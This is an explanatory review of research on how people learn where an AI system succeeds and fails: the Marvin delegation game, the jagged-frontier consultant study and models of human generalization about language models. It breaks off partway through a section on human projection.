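# Designing AI systems whose competence boundaries users can learn

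## The question and its basic terms

People who use an AI system have to decide, for each task, whether to delegate it or do it themselves. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a student who lets an AI system correct the grammar of an essay and then asks it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. The student has never seen the system plan a trip and has to guess whether it can do so well. Developers could try to make such guesses easier by building systems whose successes and failures follow patterns that people can learn from ordinary use. Whether they should is an open question, because a system with a more regular pattern of failure may also be less capable.

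The guess matters because people act on it. Biswas and colleagues had 240 US adults work through three kinds of task (spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, answering questions about pictures), ten items of each, alongside a simulated assistant. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On every item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct solution and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time. The higher that estimate, the more often they handed over the next item, even after the researchers controlled for participants' confidence in their own ability. The setting was simpler than real use in that the assistant's errors fell at random within each kind of task, so participants could learn how often it failed at grammar but not which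 sentences it would get wrong.

### The boundary and the user's guess at it

A system's *competence boundary* is the division of possible tasks into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls this the error boundary and writes it as a function f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, which takes a task x and the system's answer h(x) and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it is not. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient program, with advice from a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. If the classifier errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, that rule describes its whole competence boundary.

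Here, the user's *mental model* is a guess at this function. Bansal and colleagues write it as m: x′ → {T, F}, where x′ stands for the features of the task that the human can see. These may differ from the features the system uses. The doctor may know that a patient does not take prescribed medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may use recent test results that the doctor has not looked at. Two patients whose features differ for the classifier can then look identical to the doctor, and the classifier's mistakes will seem random to the doctor even if they follow a regular pattern in the features it uses.

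The true-or-false version is a simplification. A travel plan can be partly right, and a language model whose answers are partly random may get the same question right one time and wrong the next. For such systems, a user needs something closer to a probability of success for each task. Bansal and colleagues allow for mental models of this kind.

*Delegation* means giving a task to the AI, or accepting its answer, instead of doing the task oneself. People can therefore decide to delegate either before or after they see the AI's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer on its own unless the human players had muted it beforehand. On others, the players gave their own answer,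 saw the AI's answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final one. In one game, after the opening of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, an AI agent buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute that agent for the rest of the game. They had to make that decision before seeing the agent's later answers, so they could rely only on their mental model of it.

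*Overreliance* is delegating where the system fails, and *underreliance* is not delegating where it would succeed. When the tournament players could see the AI's suggestions, they passed up a correct one in 3.9% of cases and followed a wrong one in 1.7%. Overreliance and underreliance are behaviors, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes them from trust, which is an attitude. The review also points out that someone who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate system will do well on most measures without telling good advice from bad. In studies of reliance, researchers usually pick the tasks and leave the human as the decision maker, according to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), so less is known about how people choose for themselves what to delegate.

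### Same accuracy, different boundary

Suppose two systems, A and B, each get 80% of tasks right. System A fails on every task of one recognizable kind, such as those that involve reading a table, and succeeds on all the others. System B fails at random, so nothing the user can see distinguishes the tasks it will get wrong. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that reports average accuracy would give both systems the same score.

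Systems A and B can be worth very different amounts to a user. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments that paid people 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, charged them 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and paid nothing when they declined the recommendation and had the answer computed instead. A user who delegates every task to system B earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per task, which is no better than never using it. A user who has learned system A's boundary delegates only the four-fifths of tasks it gets right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per task. But a newcomer who delegates every task to system A also earns zero on average. A's advantage therefore depends entirely on its *learnability*, meaning how quickly and accurately people come to predict its successes and failures from limited experience.

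Gans (2026) makes the same point from an economist's perspective in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Users typically see only coarse, overall signals of quality, but they care about reliability on the task in front of them.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a richer version of the contrast, using six imagined systems that drive cars. Each has an expected validity of 62.5%, where validity is a score for how well a journey goes and can be partial. The systems differ in how their success varies with two conditions, how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. One system's success depends almost entirely on the bends and another's almost entirely on the fog, so a passenger would need to check only one condition before setting off. For two more systems, the passenger would have to weigh bends and fog together. For the remaining two, no simple function of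 the two conditions captures the pattern, if there is one. Because all six have the same expected validity, that figure would be of little help to a passenger deciding whether to cross a mountain pass in fog.

The drawings aren't based on measurements, so they don't show whether real systems resemble the orderly maps or the disorderly ones. They do show how an unreliable system could still be useful. For example, someone who knows that a car fails in fog can use it on clear days. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which one can predict that a system will work.

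A classifier's decision boundary separates the cases that get one label from those that get another, whereas its competence boundary separates the cases it labels correctly from those it gets wrong. A user can know the decision boundary exactly and still not know the competence boundary. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions a classifier that gives every case the same label. This classifier is easy to describe and explain, but knowing where it fails would require solving the original classification problem. If the doctor's classifier predicted that every patient would stay out of hospital, the doctor would always know its output in advance but would still have to work out which patients were coming back.

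Calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and its actual rate of success, is also different from having a competence boundary that users can learn. If systems A and B each attached 80% confidence to every answer, both would be perfectly calibrated, but those figures would not help anyone choose which tasks to delegate. People could still learn not to give system A tables even if it reported no confidence at all. Confidence that varied sensibly from task to task would help, but in the trivia tournament, when players and the AI disagreed, picking the answer by the model's reported confidence did about as well as chance.

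Knowing the boundary is different from having an explanation of how the system works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, adopts a distinction from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues between functional mental models, which concern how a system can be used, and structural ones, which concern how it works. A person can know in outline how a language model produces text without knowing which sums it will get wrong, or know which sums to avoid without knowing why. The two kinds of knowledge are still related, since Kulesza and colleagues found that teaching people how a music recommender worked gave them more accurate mental models of it. But an explanation of a failure often comes after the failure, too late to inform the decision to delegate.

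### From trust in automation to "jagged intelligence"

This concern predates current AI. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with automated machinery and distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. The terms overreliance and underreliance derive closely from these. Lee and See argued that trust guides people's reliance when fully understanding the automation is impractical. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) describe the same two errors in automated driving. Some drivers distrust the system and keep the wheel when it would drive more safely, while others overtrust it and put other people at risk. Much of this research was about how much people should trust a machine, but in 2019 Bansal and colleagues shifted the question to when people should trust it.

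General-purpose language models made that question harder because one system now takes on thousands of kinds of task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known evidence, a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the April 2023 version), or with GPT-4 plus a short course on prompting. One group of 385 did 18 tasks that pretests had placed within GPT-4's abilities, all part of developing and marketing a new shoe. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that a spreadsheet looked complete by itself but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get it wrong even when given all the materials.

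On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the work, did it 25.1% faster, and produced answers that graders rated more than 30% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct recommendation, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the prompting course. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups is only weakly significant. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a polished answer did not indicate that the task was within GPT-4's competence.

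Dell'Acqua and colleagues called that line the "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. It is similar to the competence boundary but not identical, since it marks where AI helps or harms the person using it, and a skilled person can sometimes fix a bad draft. The experiment had only one task outside the frontier, which the team designed to lie there. The result is good evidence that experts can fail to notice when they have crossed the line, but the experiment could not show how often they cross it in ordinary work or whether practice would have taught them to see it. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the brand case does not show what current models get wrong.

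The phrase "jagged intelligence" came a little later. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on July 25, 2024. Karpathy used it to describe the odd way leading language models could solve complex mathematical problems but fail at simple ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it before.

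Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the observation itself back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easier for computers than basic perception. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and still regard the leading models as jagged, add that the notion is centered on humans. People have uneven abilities too, and a model counts as jagged only insofar as its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. A boundary can be jagged in this sense and still be learnable. If system A's bad fifth consisted of tasks that any child could do, A would be very jagged and would surprise its users at first, but they could still learn the rule.

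### Three separate questions

Whether to build AI systems with learnable boundaries depends on three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The question is whether people can learn a competence boundary from the amount of experience they actually get. Bansal and colleagues proposed that a boundary is easier to learn if a few features describe it and it has few exceptions, and they tested this with an artificial system whose boundary they had drawn themselves. Such an experiment can show what people are able to learn, but not that anyone knows how to give a large language model a boundary like this.

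Can training change the boundary's shape? Training might move a model's failures into a region that users can recognize, or the failures might reappear elsewhere. This is a question about machine learning, and studies of users cannot answer it.

Learnability alone cannot be the goal, since, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges, a system that always fails is fully predictable. How much accuracy is worth giving up for a more learnable boundary depends heavily on how much a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16, a system that fails at random would need to be right 96% of the time to match system A at 80%, provided the user has learned A's boundary perfectly. If a wrong answer loses only 4 cents, 90% is enough. If it loses nothing, a system that fails at random is worth as much as A at the same 80% accuracy, and a developer who gives up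 any accuracy to make failures more regular has made the system worse.

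## What makes a competence boundary easy to learn

How quickly people learn where a system fails depends partly on the shape of its competence boundary. Bansal and colleagues identified two properties of a boundary that should matter, parsimony and stochasticity, and one property of the task, the number of features a person has to watch. They varied all three in a simple game. Their results are still the most direct evidence on the subject, but the players were judging an adviser that labeled colored shapes, which is very different from a language model that answers questions.

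### Parsimony, stochasticity and the number of features

*Parsimony* is how few features and conditions it takes to describe a boundary. Bansal and colleagues measure it by writing the boundary as a logical rule. The smallest part of the rule is a literal, which gives one feature one value, such as "age = old". Literals joined by "and" make a conjunction, and a rule can contain several conjunctions joined by "or". Suppose the doctor's classifier gives wrong advice about older patients with high blood pressure and about younger patients with low blood pressure. Its rule is

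(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". This rule has two conjunctions with two literals each. A classifier that failed only on older patients with high blood pressure would need just one conjunction, so its boundary would be more parsimonious.

The number of conditions in a rule depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a doctor might remember the two-part rule as a single condition, "patients whose blood pressure is typical for their age." Bansal and colleagues chose logical rules so that they could vary complexity in a controlled way. They acknowledged that any other format would have required further assumptions about how people represent a boundary.

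*Stochasticity* is the degree to which a system's successes and failures depart from the best available rule for predicting them. A classifier that fails on every young patient with low blood pressure, and on nobody else, has no stochasticity. If it gets 10% of those patients right, the same rule still covers all its failures, but a doctor who follows the rule will sometimes reject good advice.

*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. With more features, more rules could explain a failure. If every feature has two possible values, there are 12 rules that specify the values of exactly two features when cases have three features, and 84 when they have seven. The number of rules that combine two of these goes from 66 to 3,486, though some reduce to simpler rules. People don't check candidate rules one by one, but having more candidates leaves more ways for a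 first guess to be wrong.

### The Marvin game

The players, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, acted as inspectors on an assembly line. An AI adviser called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not. The worker could accept Marvin's label, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Workers saw the result after every choice. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so workers couldn't get better at spotting defects and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

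Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't making an effort. This probably also removed some people who tried to learn the boundary and couldn't. The results therefore describe about 19 higher-scoring workers in each condition and may make the boundary look easier to learn than it is.

On average, workers' choices moved closer to the best possible policy over the rounds. One worker, for example, could see three features of each object, and Marvin failed on every small circle, whatever its color. She lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on small red circles, and for a while she overrode it on red circles generally. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before she learned to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she worked out that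 color was irrelevant and played perfectly from then on. She made most of her mistakes before round 45 of 100.

Her early guesses show two ways a mental model can be partly right. An *over-fitted* model misses some of the system's failures, which leads to overreliance, as when she distrusted Marvin only on small red circles. An *over-generalized* model includes cases the system gets right, which leads to underreliance, as it would have if she had distrusted Marvin on all small shapes. Overreliance was much more expensive in this game, because accepting a wrong label cost 16 cents while rejecting a right one only gave up 4. Her guess about red circles was wrong in both directions, since it included large red circles and left out small blue ones.

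To test parsimony, the researchers compared a rule with one conjunction, such as "red and square", with a rule with two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Some features may be easier to notice than others, so they gave different workers equivalent rules built from different colors and shapes. Workers who faced one conjunction earned more over the last 50 rounds than workers who faced two. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose from two to seven.

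Adding literals to a single conjunction had the opposite effect. For a given number of features, workers scored higher when the rule had more literals, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. "Small red circles" is a longer description than "small circles", but it covers fewer objects. If the errors also became rarer, workers would have earned more even without learning the rule any better, because Marvin gave them more correct labels to accept. The experiment therefore supports limiting the number of separate kinds of failure much more strongly than it supports keeping the description of each kind short.

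### When the rule has exceptions

In the games described so far, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. Bansal and colleagues also tried boundaries with exceptions. Two conditions had one-sided errors, where Marvin failed on only some of the objects that fitted the rule (85% in one condition and 70% in the other) and on none of the others. Another condition had two-sided errors, where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't.

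The share of workers who made the best choice rose to 100% during the game when errors were one-sided, but stayed close to 50% when they were two-sided.

The value of learning the boundary changed along with the errors, so the results don't show that people can't learn a boundary with errors on both sides. Accepting Marvin's label pays on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. The payoffs in this table come from applying the game's rewards to the published error rates; Bansal and colleagues do not report them.

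| Marvin's error rate outside the rule | Marvin's error rate inside the rule | Average payoff for accepting outside | Average payoff for accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In every row, the best policy is to accept outside the rule and compute inside it. But with two-sided errors, this policy earns only 1 cent per object outside the rule, a quarter of what it earns in the other conditions, so workers who understood the rule perfectly had little reason to act on it. They would also have struggled to tell that accepting paid at all, because Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the rule and the break-even point was 80%. A worker would need to see about 200 outcomes there for that gap to reach two standard errors, and the game lasted only 100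 rounds.

Bansal's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, reports further results from the same game, dividing workers' scores by the best policy's score to adjust for how much there was to earn. Two-sided errors still reduced workers' share of the best score much more than one-sided errors did. But the adjustment only partly solves the problem, because two-sided errors also lower the best possible score, so a single mistake takes away a larger share of it. Suppose that one object in five fits the rule and that a worker plays 100 rounds perfectly except for one wrong acceptance for an object that fits the rule. On average, that mistake lowers the score by 5% of the best possible score when the rule has no exceptions and by 16% when errors are two-sided.

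The scores therefore can't separate a failure to learn from a lack of incentive. A better test would pay people a fixed amount each time they correctly predicted whether Marvin was about to fail. Bansal asked workers to describe when they thought Marvin was wrong, and graded the descriptions without looking at the workers' scores. Workers with correct descriptions earned the most, followed by those whose descriptions were partly correct. Counting the correct descriptions under each kind of boundary would be better evidence about learning than comparing earnings.

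The one-sided conditions avoid most of this difficulty, since accepting Marvin's recommendation on an object outside the rule always earned 4 cents. Bansal and colleagues report that exceptions made learning harder in these conditions too. They cite the 70% condition, in which Marvin was right more often but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. But if the objects in question fitted the rule, the workers who declined were right to do so, because accepting Marvin's recommendation on such objects lost 10 cents on average.

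### Regular for the machine, random for the user

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real system's boundary might have exceptions. The system may lack the information it needs to predict the outcome fully. Its developers may have accepted mistakes on borderline cases to get a simpler model that works better on new data. The third reason is *representation mismatch*, where the user, like the doctor, sees different features from those the classifier uses.

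For example, suppose the doctor's classifier fails on every patient with a certain abnormal test result and on nobody else. In the classifier's own features, this rule has one literal and no exceptions. The doctor hasn't seen the test result but does know each patient's age. If 70% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have the abnormal result, the doctor's best rule from age alone is that the classifier fails on older patients. This rule is wrong for 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, so it has errors on both sides, much like the condition in which Marvin's workers made the least progress. An engineer who could see the full record would learn the same boundary easily. A developer therefore can't judge how learnable a system's boundary is without knowing what its users can see.

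Showing the doctor the test result would remove the exceptions, but it would also give the doctor another feature to watch, and scores in the Marvin game fell as features were added. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers weigh the accuracy each feature adds against the harm it does to users' mental models. They also warn that a simpler boundary may be more stochastic. A classifier that failed unpredictably on some older and some younger patients would help a doctor little, even if "older patients" were the shortest rule that fitted most of its errors.

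### What people expect before they start

The game gave workers no information about which objects Marvin would get wrong. People usually have expectations about a real system before they use it, and these can make even a simple boundary hard to see.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 Mechanical Turk workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The AI scores came from older language-model systems, which the researchers chose because their accuracy on each topic was close to the other people's. On average, participants who got no feedback rated the AI 3 points higher than themselves, but other people only 0.8 points higher.

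The researchers analyzed these estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a person's score by the difference between ability and difficulty, θ = a − d. Here, a was the ability a participant attributed to the AI, and d was how difficult the participant thought the questions were for it. A model with a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than a model with one general ability. So people noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they assumed that its abilities across topics were much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the real correlations were similar for both.

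This assumption misled participants. After the first round of feedback on the weaker AI systems, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, even though they had already been underestimating the AI at math and video games. By the end, their estimates for different topics were still too close to the overall average.

A rule such as "weak at art history" is about as parsimonious as a boundary can be, and all participants could see the topic. But the feedback was coarser than Marvin's. Participants saw a total for each set of 12 questions, with four sets per topic. The AI's scores also differed by degree instead of switching between success and failure. These differences probably slowed learning, but they don't explain why participants treated the AI's abilities as more uniform than a person's. Biswas and colleagues found a similar carryover with their simulated assistant.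 When participants' final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that could affect how people respond to a boundary. *Alignment* is whether the boundary lies where users expect, and *clarity* is how certain users are about where it lies. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at almost everything else, but its users know this and rely on it without hesitation. Alignment should still help, because people need fewer examples to learn a boundary that matches their expectations.

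In one experiment, 577 US adults saw an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. The complexity of the failed diagrams mattered much less, with average bids of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

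Anthis and colleagues suggest that people didn't mind the unexpected pattern because it was as easy to notice as the expected one. That is plausible, but average bids can't show whether participants learned either pattern. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid low on those and high on complex ones, and averaging would hide this difference. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the tool fails at random or on diagrams whose labels contain unusual characters. They expect these failures to put people off more than visible failures on easy tasks. This experiment would nearly repeat the test of stochasticity with generative AI.

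### From colored shapes to open-ended assistants

The Marvin game shows that people with no prior knowledge of a system can find a simple rule for its failures within 100 rounds if conditions are favorable, meaning that they can see the relevant features and learn the outcome each time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of 74 studies, found that people and AI systems tended to do better together in studies where participants were told how their decisions turned out. But someone who asks an assistant to summarize a long contract may never find out that the summary left out a clause.

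A regular boundary can even do harm if people don't recognize it. Vicente et al. (2025) had 86 medical students classify simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some had advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors on one type of case and was accurate on all the others. This is the kind of boundary that the Marvin results favor. Yet these students made more errors on that type of case than students without AI, and they continued to after the AI was removed. They seem to have learned the AI's mistakes as facts about the disease. Marvin's workers couldn't do this, because the correct labels were random and there was nothing about defects to learn.

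Users of an open-ended assistant also have to work out which features matter. Marvin's workers could see that objects differed in size, color and shape, but a language model's user has to think of a possible feature, such as the length of a document or whether the answer involves counting, before noticing that failures are related to it. The user also writes the request, and Anthis and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the user or the tool is more at fault for an error. A user who blames the wording will try again and may learn nothing about the boundary.

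Higher accuracy also makes a boundary harder to learn, because people learn it largely from the failures they see. If Marvin failed on one object in five, the worker who needed about 45 rounds would have seen roughly nine failures in those rounds. She would need about 900 tasks to see as many from an assistant that fails on one task in a hundred. The rarer failures would do less damage in total, but a user could work with such a system for months and still have little idea where it goes wrong.

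Researchers have barely begun to test these points on current systems. Anthis and colleagues noted in April 2026 that much of the evidence on reliance comes from conventional tools, including those that make simple two-way recommendations like Marvin's, and that it is unclear how far this evidence applies to generative AI. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human-factors paper on mental models in human-AI teams, reported that little prior research had compared different patterns of AI error.

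## How people infer what an AI can do from a few answers

The workers in the Marvin game saw up to 100 outcomes, all from the same kind of task. Someone deciding whether to let an assistant draft a contract may have seen it answer only a handful of questions, none about contracts, and has to generalize from those answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize this way and what happens when they get it wrong.

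### Performance on the questions people choose

Researchers usually score a model on a fixed set of questions. In Vafa and colleagues' notation, f is the model, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if its answer to question x is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If question x makes up a share p(x) of the test, the model's performance is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

which is its average accuracy. In ordinary use, people decide which questions to give a model, and they may choose differently for different models. If h(x | f) is the share of a model's use that goes to question x, its performance where people deploy it is

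Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

(Here h stands for human choice, whereas Bansal and colleagues used it for the system's answer.) A more capable model answers more questions correctly, which raises this figure. But its successes may also encourage people to give it questions it can't answer, which lowers the figure.

People choose which questions to give a model according to their beliefs about it. For example, they might delegate a question whenever they think the chance of a correct answer is above some threshold. The *human generalization function*, written b(x | x′, f), gives a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to a different question, x′. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident about its elementary math but learn nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

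One model *dominates* another if it correctly answers every question that the other does. The dominant model can never score lower on a fixed test, but Vafa and colleagues prove that it can when people choose which questions to ask each model. This is possible whenever the dominant model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. In their proof, people ask the dominant model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the dominant model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1.

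Real people don't choose questions this perversely, and the theorem doesn't establish how often their actual choices produce a reversal. The paper's more realistic example has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. A narrow model gets all the arithmetic right and nothing else. A broad model gets all the arithmetic and multivariable calculus right, but none of the single-variable calculus. A user correctly works out that the narrow model can only do arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user sees the broad model solve multivariable problems, assumes it can also do single-variable calculus because students learn that first, and gives it all 300 questions, of which it gets 200 right.

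The broad model is only 67% accurate where the user deploys it, compared with 100% for the narrow model. But the broad model also gives 100 more right answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. If a right answer is worth v and a wrong one costs c, the narrow model is worth 100v and the broad one is worth 200v − 100c. The broad model is therefore worse only if an error costs more than a right answer is worth. In the Marvin game, a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16, so the narrow model would earn 400 cents and the broad one would lose 800. If errors cost nothing, the broad model would earn 800 cents.

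### What changes people's minds

Vafa and colleagues measured the human generalization function by surveying people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Respondents saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers didn't tell respondents which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU has exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of tasks chosen because language models had performed poorly on them. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments.

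In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most estimates didn't change. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and used more of these pairs as the survey went on. Their best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they trained on the survey responses. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT would rank the first higher 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor given only whether the model's answer was correct reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. The wording of the questions therefore matters, and people react to it similarly enough for a program to learn the pattern.

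The 0.81 probably overstates how predictable people are in general. Two-thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the program rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it rated least likely. Pairs in between should be harder to predict.

Errors changed people's minds more often than successes did. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT's average predicted probability that a person would change their belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These probabilities don't measure how much beliefs changed.

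This asymmetry need not be a bias. In their study of delegation across three tasks, Biswas and colleagues compared participants with an ideal learner whose belief after c successes and f failures is (S·p + c) / (S + c + f), where p is the starting belief and S is the number of earlier observations it is worth. With a starting belief of 70% and an S of 10, one success raises the belief to 73% and one failure lowers it to 64%. The failure moves the belief more than twice as far because it is more surprising. People who expect a model to succeed should therefore react more to its errors.

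On average, participants in that experiment revised their estimates by about half as much as the ideal learner. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that participants didn't change their estimate at all after 67.3% of outcomes. When they did change it, they moved it almost as far as the ideal learner would have. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

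Someone may have learned from an answer even if their estimate doesn't change. After the success in the example above, the ideal learner moves by only 3 points, and many people would round off a change that small on a scale from 0 to 100. Biswas and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether people rounded, got tired or failed to learn. The same doubt applies to the unchanged estimates in Vafa and colleagues' survey, where respondents saw only one answer before revising. Several small unreported changes could still add up to a large one over a week of use.

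### Scoring models against people's beliefs

Vafa and colleagues then asked which models behave as people expect. Their measure, *weighted generalized accuracy*, starts from a score for each question:

ℓ = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here, y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly. The score is higher when people are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The weight α is how much an error costs compared with the value of a right answer. Someone facing that cost should delegate only if b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 gives a threshold of 50% and α = 99 gives a threshold of 99%. The researchers averaged the score over pairs of questions and divided by what perfectly accurate beliefs would have earned. They tested eight models, including these four:

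| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold but lowest at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca, one of the smallest models, scored highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to use them for.

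At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. By this measure, people would have been a little over 60% confident, on average, in the wrong answers of both Alpaca and GPT-4, and slightly more confident in GPT-4's. But the table doesn't show that a cautious user would suffer more errors with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. Dividing by the best achievable score removes most of the benefit of making fewer errors, and the measure averages people's beliefs without counting how often they would have delegated.

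At the 50% threshold, GPT-4's lead may mostly reflect its accuracy. Suppose someone is 60% confident that either of two models will answer any given question correctly. A model that gets 80% of questions right would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and one that gets 40% right would score 0.48. The more accurate model scores higher even though this person knows nothing about which questions either model gets wrong.

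The beliefs were also simulated, because respondents hadn't judged these eight models on all the sampled questions. The researchers used BERT to predict when a belief would change and estimated the new belief from average survey responses. Each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the gap between Alpaca and GPT-4 at the 99% threshold was only 0.013. A different scoring rule gave a similar ranking but relied on the same simulated beliefs.

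GPT-4 may have scored low at the 99% threshold because it is more accurate. Someone who sees one answer from a more accurate model is more likely to see a correct one. If that makes them more confident in general, they will also be more confident about the questions the model gets wrong. People can't learn much from one answer about where a model fails, but they might distinguish its strengths from its weaknesses much better after seeing twenty. Vafa and colleagues list generalization from several answers as a subject for future research, along with differences between people and changes in their beliefs over time.

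### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People's generalizations from a few answers may be more accurate for other people than for AI. In a small additional study, Vafa and colleagues had respondents judge answers to chemistry and logic questions without telling them whether each answer came from a person or a language model. When the answers came from a person, greater confidence that the next answer would be right went with a higher chance that it was. For language models, the relationship was less clear. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is weak evidence by itself.

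Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a reason for this difference. They suggest that people assume whatever is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI, which they call *human projection*. Their model has two parts. The first weighs ability against difficulty, as item response theory does, so success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The second part describes how difficult people think a task is for AI:

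perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

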